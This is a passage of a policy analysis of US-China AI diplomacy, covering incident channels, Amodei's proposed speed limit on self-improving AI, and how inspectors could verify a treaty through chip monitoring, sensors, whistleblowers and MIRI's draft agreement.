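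The AI channel is also what diplomats call a confidence-building measure, an agreement that makes misunderstanding less likely without restricting what either side may build. A government could report every accident promptly and still train more powerful models as fast as it could. Bessent likewise said he expected the military understanding to have no effect on the competition for AI supremacy.

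In the stop-or-race game, an incident channel does not change what a state gains by racing alone. It shows a state whether its rival is racing only by chance, when something goes wrong. It could even make a race slightly more tolerable by reducing the risk of an accidental war. If the payoff from racing together rises from 1 to 1.5 and racing alone is worth 2, the chance of the rival stopping that a state needs to see before it should stop too rises from 11 to 16 per cent. This drawback is small, and the channel would still be worth having to reduce the risk of accidental war.

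The channel could still help indirectly if officials who handled a few incidents honestly came to trust each other's word. It would also require both governments to learn what happens inside their AI companies, which they would need to know to enforce any stricter agreement.

### What each government suspects

Berkowitz notes that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in AI. If he believes that, supporters of a safety measure that slows American companies have to justify it as a way of staying ahead. Bessent treats the American lead itself as a safety measure, calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks.

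American policy in November followed the same reasoning. Three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The new rule also covered Chinese companies that rent computing power in data centres abroad. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury, which leads the dialogue with China, helped write the rule.

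China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published a week before the Shenzhen meeting, welcomed dialogue but accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting technology exports. Global Times, another state newspaper, had described Amodei's pacing proposal in September as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto). A joint slowdown would indeed tend to preserve the American lead, and China would be wary of it even if it made both countries safer, for fear that the United States would gain more.

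Two scientists in China, neither of whom speaks for the Chinese government, have made a similar case more calmly. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over a single worry. Gong Ke argued that the pace of AI should be set by evidence and market forces, not by powerful people with an interest in the outcome.

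Their position leaves room for agreement. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Amodei wants a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. These dangers overlap, so a negotiator could try to write a rule that covered both. The harder disagreement is over ordinary progress, which Gao wants to continue and Amodei would also slow.

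The two governments also prefer different forums. Xi wants the United Nations to lead on AI regulation, where China has a better chance of winning support from countries that resent American dominance. Kratsios said in September that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance". Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The joint guardrails he announced a day later would therefore presumably have to be an arrangement between the two governments, without supervision by an international body.

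### Whether the two governments could agree on more

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree to. He told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Roussel and colleagues' model gives some support to this reasoning, since a pause in the model was harder to sustain when one side had a small lead than when neither did. McGuire still sees value in dialogue as a way for each government to understand the risks.

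The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a more ambitious proposal in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. He argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would move the talks from reporting accidents to preventing them. His proposal is close to the American agenda, since Bessent had proposed exchanging methods for testing models before release.

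Others want the governments to start small. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about each country's view of the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought later agreements could build on even a modest one.

Events since September support McGuire's view so far. The two presidents spoke more warmly about guardrails in November than before, but by December neither government had published a rule, a threshold or the date of another session. But two months is a short time in diplomacy, and the limit McGuire describes could still change. The Soviet Union and the United States opened their hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty within a year of nearly going to war over Cuba. They had been negotiating over tests since 1958, so the crisis sped up work that was already well advanced. If a serious AI accident sped up talks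 today, American and Chinese negotiators would have much less to build on.

Exchanging test methods may be a realistic next step because a government can explain how it tests for dangers without handing over its models. But a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information about making one, which neither government would want to share.

### Two governments compared with many

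The United States and China have moved more slowly by themselves than at the summits, contrary to what one would expect if fewer parties agree more easily. The signatories at Bletchley announced their declaration on the first day of the summit. After the Geneva talks, the two governments took 28 months to hold another formal session on AI.

The two-state talks did better when judged by the subjects they covered. A gathering of 80 countries could hardly have agreed on who controls American and Chinese nuclear weapons, and a hotline is useful mainly to the two governments it connects. The summits produced broad statements of concern that almost anyone could sign. These differences reflect what each group chose to discuss as much as its size. In November Trump and Xi also met President Putin of Russia, the first meeting of all three. They agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear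 risks, which was about as much as Trump and Xi had just achieved on AI guardrails.

A better test holds the number of parties constant. Talks between the United States and China lapsed in 2024, but the two countries agreed on a channel in 2026. In between, AI agents had broken into real organisations, which gave both governments a concrete event to worry about. The two governments were also negotiating over tariffs and could easily add AI to the agenda. Oye recommended linking issues in this way, but doing so also carries a risk. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue could too, since the same officials lead both sets of talks.

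Losing a member also does more damage to a small group. A two-state dialogue ends if either side loses interest, whereas the other governments in Paris still had a statement after the United States, the country with the most advanced AI companies, refused to sign. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Geneva talks had depended on Biden in much the same way and did not continue after he left office.

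## Proposals for a verified treaty on AI development

No agreement between the United States and China so far stops either country from building more powerful AI. A treaty that did would need a way for each government to check the other's compliance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact between the two could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Researchers have been designing these checks since 2023, and a few have drafted whole treaties.

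### Amodei's four levels of agreement

The last step of Dario Amodei's September plan is coordination with authoritarian governments. He divides this coordination into four levels, which the Indian newspaper DT Next describes in order of difficulty. The right-hand column below is an inference from the terms and not part of his list.

| Level | What the states would agree | What each would have to prove |
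|---|---|---|
| 1 | To ban plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or helping users to make them | That its public models refuse such requests and its own laboratories make none |
| 2 | To test models before release for cyber and biological risks, possibly through a global standards body | That every model it releases is the one that passed the test |
| 3 | To set a speed limit on models that can build improved versions of themselves | When it finished each new model, and what research the model has done since |
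| 4 | To limit the overall rate of AI development substantially, or pause it | That nobody in its territory is secretly training a large model |

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Each government could check part of the other's compliance without permission by asking the other country's public models dangerous questions. But most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who has the weights can train the models to stop refusing. A ban on helping users with bioterrorism might therefore have to cover what developers teach their models. Questioning public models also would not expose a secret state laboratory, a gap that the Biological Weapons Convention had too.

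At the second level, a developer could cheat by testing one model and releasing another. Comparing the two models' digital fingerprints would help detect this. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a model's weights that changes if any weight changes. Anyone could make the comparison for an open-weight model, but for a closed one somebody would need access to the company's servers. The rule would also not cover models that a state never releases, including its military ones.

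A full pause would be the hardest to verify, because a state would have to prove that the paused development is not happening anywhere on its territory. Amodei considers a global pause unlikely for this reason, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's second essay, in November, made the speed limit specific. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a new model may help build the next one. He compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. Two governments could adopt the same rule. Anthropic already keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, with an exemption for safety work.

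A small example shows what the wait would do. Suppose the next model takes 90 days to build, and each new model halves the time needed for its successor. The models then take 90, 45, 22.5 days and so on. These numbers never add up to more than 180, so in theory a developer could get through any number of generations in six months. With a waiting period of *w* days between generations, it finishes model number *k* after

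180(1 − 2^−*k*) + *w*(*k* − 1) days.

In the first year, this allows 14 models if *w* is 14, four if *w* is 60, and three if *w* is 90. Later, the wait alone limits the pace, so a 60-day rule never permits more than about six models a year. Real research would not speed up so neatly. Still, the rule would slow developers only a little while people do most of the work, and a great deal once AI does. Amodei argues that going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast gives up relatively little strategic advantage.

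The wait also makes the limit easier to check. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, inspectors could not enforce a limit on how fast it moves. Under Amodei's rule, they would need to know only when the developer finished training each model and when it started work on the model's successors. Lambert's objection still partly applies, because the rule covers only models that advance the frontier. A developer could also release improvements so small that none counts as a new model.

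### How inspectors could check a data centre

Most plans for verification start from the chips, because a large model needs thousands of specialised chips and only a few companies can make them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the basic design, in three stages:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the neural network's weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
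2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how it produced those weights.
3. Inspectors monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody can collect a large number of chips they don't know about.

Shavit wanted governments to be highly confident that nobody was breaking the rules, without seeing developers' models, data or training settings. Ordinary consumer devices would be exempt.

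The inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a state secretly uses *m* of its *N* chips for a banned run, and inspectors pick *k* chips at random, they find at least one of those *m* chips with probability 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*. If a state with a million chips used 3,000 of them to cheat, inspecting 1,000 chips would catch it 95 per cent of the time. If it needed only 300 chips, the same inspection would catch it 26 per cent of the time, and the inspectors would have to examine 10,000 chips to raise that to 95 per cent.

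A snapshot is useful only if inspectors can tell where the weights came from. One method is to have the developer record fingerprints of its data, code and half-finished models during training. Inspectors then choose a stretch of the run at random, repeat it from one saved version of the model, and check whether the result matches the next saved version. The developer must not be able to invent a small, legal run afterwards that appears to produce the weights of a large, illegal one. Shavit treats this as a new variant of a known problem called proof of learning. Chips also introduce tiny rounding differences, so a repeated run may not match exactly even when the developer is honest. Inspectors can allow a margin for error, but a generous margin makes cheating easier.

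Mauricio Baker and colleagues extended the approach in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six layers of verification. They sort the layers by where the evidence comes from:

- **The chip itself.** It could issue a certificate, protected by its hardware, of the work it has done.
- **Equipment near the chip.** Taps could record the traffic between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs such as power use.
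- **People.** Staff could report violations through a whistleblower programme.

Several layers of verification are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of six layers misses a violation half the time. If their failures are independent, all six miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. If one flaw, such as a hacked chip, disables three of them, the remaining three all miss it 12.5 per cent of the time.

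### Looking for hidden sites

This equipment is useless in a building inspectors don't know about. Spies and satellites can look for new power lines, cooling plant and unexplained chip purchases. A treaty could also let inspectors visit suspicious sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any member demand such a visit at short notice, but no member appears ever to have done so, and the right alone may not deter much.

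Whistleblowers could in principle expose a secret project. If it employs 300 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 95 per cent. But the Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands and ran for well over a decade before a senior scientist defected, so the yearly chance that any one person talks can be far below 1 per cent. A hidden AI project may also need fewer people each year as AI systems take over the research, which would leave fewer people who could expose it.

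### What exists today

Some of the parts needed to verify a treaty are ready. Governments already know roughly where most large data centres are and who bought the chips, through satellites, spies and export licences. Outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic. Some recent chips can produce a signed report of the software they are running. Verification still lacks a register of chips that both governments accept, sensors that neither could tamper with, and a tested way to prove what a training run did.

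The missing parts would probably take very different amounts of time. Inspectors could start counting chips within months if both governments let them in. Sensors would take longer, because engineers from both countries would have to take them apart and agree that they measured only what they should. In the talks on medium-range missiles, negotiators had to settle access for one such sensor during a second round that lasted more than two and a half years. Features built into chips would take longest, because designers need years to develop a new chip and old chips stay in use. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, older chips would still supply an eighth of the total after three years.

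China may also refuse to trust anything built into an American chip. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold in China, after members of Congress had proposed location tracking for exported chips. A feature that lets an inspector read a chip's memory would raise much more suspicion.

Governments could begin work on verification before they agree on any limit. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. When Anthropic proposed a verifiable pause that June, it pointed to arms-control agreements but was "short on specifics", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t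 convinced*.

### A complete draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Campaigners began drafting treaties before anyone knew how to verify them. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. A related plan, *Taking control* (2023), divides AI development into tiers by computing power. States would forbid development above a "moratorium threshold", regulate it between that and a lower "danger threshold", and leave it unrestricted below both.

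In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for years, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) to show what such a ban could look like. The proposed agreement, which might have to last for decades, has four main parts.

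**Limits on training.** A coalition of states would limit the total number of operations in an AI training run. There are two thresholds, as in *Taking control*, and states could change both during or after the negotiations.

**Control of chips.** AI chips would operate in monitored facilities. Inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, because MIRI thinks reliable checks probably require it.

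The coalition would restrict algorithmic research that brings superintelligence closer and research that would undermine the agreement, such as research into training a powerful model without the monitored chips. MIRI added a list of permitted research, which the parties would update, so that scientists know what they may do.

The coalition would deny outsiders and cheats AI chips and the supplies needed to make them. It would also use ordinary pressure against them, such as sanctions and visa bans.

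The coalition's pressure should work well against most countries. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent. If all three joined, the remaining countries would together hold about 5 per cent, and few of them could make advanced chips themselves. But the coalition would depend heavily on the United States and China. If China left, the coalition could not make up for the loss by pressing other countries.

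The limits on research are the hardest part of MIRI's draft to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't detect a mathematician looking for a better algorithm at home. MIRI's supporters could reply that researchers need chips to test their ideas at scale, and that inspectors would be watching the chips. That is probably true of large experiments, but it is less clear for the small ones that often come first.

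A body with this much control over computing would also need oversight. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, criticized Amodei's plan for American law on this point, saying Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Voters would have less direct control over an international authority than over American officials.

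Some treaty proposals are less severe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several and recommends a conditional treaty, in which computing power is only an "initial filter" for identifying models that may be risky. Governments would accept such a treaty more easily because development would continue unless a problem is found, but they would have to agree in each case on whether there is a problem.

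### How better algorithms erode a limit on computing power

A treaty's limit on training compute would become less effective as algorithms improved, just as a cap agreed among companies would. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 operations. A good 2023 chip, doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, completes around 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, so a run at the limit would need about 2,900 chips for 100 days. If, each year, better algorithms halve the computing power needed, reaching the same capability in 100 days would take about 360 chips after three years and 90 after five.

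To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a cheat among a million chips, inspectors would need to examine about 1,000 chips now, 8,000 in three years and 33,000 in five. A secret site would also become much easier to hide, since the 90 chips a cheat would need by then fit in a large room.

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and *Taking control* gives the task to a new international body called MAGIC. *International Agreements on AI Safety* finds that treaty proposals generally start with lower thresholds than national laws do, which leaves more margin. But a limit that keeps falling eventually applies to universities and ordinary businesses. A treaty that began by regulating a few dozen giant data centres would have to regulate thousands of small ones, and governments would face more domestic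 pressure to leave it.

MIRI also wants to restrict research on algorithms, although compliance is hard to check, because researchers keep halving the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If they stopped, a cap on computing power would continue to limit models to the level of ability the negotiators intended.

### Whether SALT is a good comparison

Amodei compares his speed limit to the Cold War agreements that capped missiles, such as SALT, which reduced the possible destruction while leaving each country its deterrent. Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express, replies that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles. He writes that the speed limit requires "a speedometer nobody has built". He thinks the 1963 test ban is the better guide, because it prohibited only explosions each side could detect from a distance. The trade site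 EM360Tech makes a similar point about a pause, noting that the same data centres and chips are used for ordinary work and for training frontier models.

An equally important difference between missiles and AI is that cheating on a limit to the speed of AI progress compounds. Suppose two states agree to let their AI double in capability once a year, and one secretly doubles it every six months. After three years the honest state's AI has improved eightfold and the other's sixty-fourfold. By contrast, if each side may have 1,000 missiles and one secretly builds 100 more, it has 10 per cent more than it should, and the other can still destroy it in return. A system for monitoring AI self-improvement therefore has to detect even a small violation soon, while a missile treaty can tolerate missing one.

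One of several replies is to limit something that a satellite can count. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap the number of gigawatts of new data centres. Self-improving AI would need an enormous amount of new capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it. Similarly, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute has suggested that governments could restrict the electricity and water that data centres use in their own countries.

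A cap on construction would be about as easy to verify as the naval limits of 1922, but it would not restrict how countries use existing data centres. A country that used a fifth of its chips for research and the rest for customers could multiply its research computing by five by moving all of them to research. The parties would also have to agree on shares. Based on the Korea Times' figures, the United States has five times China's capacity. If both grew in proportion, China would be accepting that ratio permanently. If each could add capacity equal to 10 per cent of today's world total, the ratio would fall to 3.4, and American legislators would question the agreement.

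Another reply is that the two kinds of data centre, which look alike from outside, can be told apart from inside. Chips training one large model together exchange far more data than chips answering separate questions, and taps on the cables could detect the difference. This would help enforce a cap on training, but it would help less with self-improvement, because an AI designing its successor spends much of its time reading results and writing code. Sensors could not distinguish this from writing code for a customer. Somebody would have to see what the model was writing, which is much more information than satellites had to collect for SALT.

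The comparison therefore fits some of Amodei's levels better than others. Limits on buildings and chips resemble SALT, while a speed limit is more like the missile talks of the 1980s, which succeeded only after both sides found inspections they could accept.

### Punishing a great power

If inspectors caught the United States or China cheating, the other could impose sanctions, cut off supplies or leave the treaty. Rivals might also turn to sabotage. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning that Beijing could disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

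If one state cheats, the other can deter it by leaving the treaty, as long as it leaves in time. Let *D* be how long a violation stays hidden, *R* how long the honest state needs to restart its own development, and *T* how long the cheat needs to gain a decisive advantage. Cheating is futile if *D* + *R* is less than *T*. For example, if inspectors take three months to detect a violation and the honest state takes two to restart, the treaty is safe as long as the cheat needs more than five months to gain a decisive advantage. Both countries therefore have a reason to keep their research teams and data centres ready during a slowdown, since this shortens *R*. But it also shortens *T*, because a cheat with everything ready can move faster too.

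Sanctions could make cheating less attractive, but they would have to hurt within a few months, and the cases of Iraq and the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk took years.

Chips are more promising, because they affect the race itself. Suppose the United States sold China advanced chips only while China kept the treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, this would raise *S*, the largest reward one state can offer the other for compliance. In the earlier example, where success in a secret breach was worth 2,000 and *S* was 50, inspectors had to detect an unfinished programme 76 per cent of the time. If the promise of chips raised *S* to 80, they would need to detect it only 46 per cent of the time, so inspections could be less intrusive.

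Chips sold to China as a reward for compliance couldn't be taken back, and they would speed up its research if the treaty failed. The reward would also become less valuable to China as its own chip industry improved, so the leverage from offering chips is probably greatest now.

### Slowing down together while widening the lead

The United States currently uses its control over chips differently, withholding them regardless of what China does about safety, in order to stay ahead. Amodei wants to continue this policy while negotiating. In November he again described the third step of his plan as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also wants the government to act against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei supports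 for these purposes.

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The gap closes by half a month every month, so it lasts 16 months. In that time the Americans make progress that would have taken eight months at full speed, so they gain eight months for safety work. They would gain the same eight months at any other reduced speed, because their lead limits how much time they can gain. Now suppose export controls slow the Chinese developers to three-quarters speed. The gap then lasts 32 months and the Americans gain 16, so the controls double the time for safety work without any agreement.

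Amodei adds that a wider American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits later, The Indian Express reports. This is hard to reconcile with his fears of a destructive swarm within a year and of AI that may soon be able to build its own successors. If he is right about those dates, a negotiating position that takes three years to prepare would come too late.

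China's reaction is the other difficulty. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could convince Chinese leaders that they were running out of time, and they might act while they still could. Shultz accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war with the country whose help on safety the United States most needs. Sinha counts three paragraphs about chips in the September essay and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

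The two aims can still be pursued together, as when the Nixon administration sought both limits on missiles and an advantage over the Soviet Union in the same negotiations. Whether the controls help bring about an agreement depends on whether the United States would relax them in return for verified restraint. If it would, they give China a reason to agree, and the more they hurt China, the stronger that reason is. If the United States would keep them regardless, China would gain only the shared safety from a slowdown and would also have to accept second place. In November, when the government tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it seemed more likely to keep the controls regardless.

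Trading away the controls would mean giving up some of the extra months they provide, which total eight in the example. A treaty that lasted a year or more would be worth more than that, but the time gained from the controls doesn't depend on China keeping its word.

### Checking a company and checking a state

Anthropic's evaluators are supposed to get desks, badges, company laptops and much the same permissions as its internal risk teams. Amodei says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company does what it claims. They can read internal messages, talk to engineers, and find out which model wrote which piece of code, which is the evidence that a speed limit on self-improvement requires.

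China would not give American inspectors this kind of access to DeepSeek, and the United States would not give it to Chinese inspectors at Anthropic, whose models US security agencies use. Rival inspectors could at best count chips and read sealed sensors, because inspection conflicts with secrecy. That conflict has already kept friendly evaluators from getting all the access they were promised. If Anthropic hesitates to show its methods to people it invited, a foreign government will get much less access.

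| | Evaluators in a consenting company | Inspectors from a rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Yes | Probably |
| Training or ordinary use | Yes | With taps or sensors |
| Which model did the research | Yes, with full access | Very unlikely |
| Hidden or military projects | No | Only with intelligence or a right to visit |

The evaluators' dependence on the company's consent is also their weakness. Sinha points out that a bank's supervisor employs its examiners, whereas an AI company invites and contracts its own evaluators and keeps a "narrow" power to redact what they write. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution calls independent auditing a voluntary, company-controlled step until the commitments are firm and public. A company can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, but a treaty inspector has a right to be there, even if he sees less.

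Governments might combine the two. Under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, each state keeps accounts of its own nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check them. In an AI treaty, each government could place its own evaluators in its companies, and foreign inspectors could check the evaluators' reports against chip counts and sensor readings. If the evaluators reported that a model had done no research for 60 days but the sensors showed its chips working at full power, the inspectors would know to ask what the chips had been doing. China and the United States would each still have to trust that the other's evaluators were not covering for their own country's companies. The evaluators and inspectors would also not see a project that a government ran in secret, because there would be no company to let them in.
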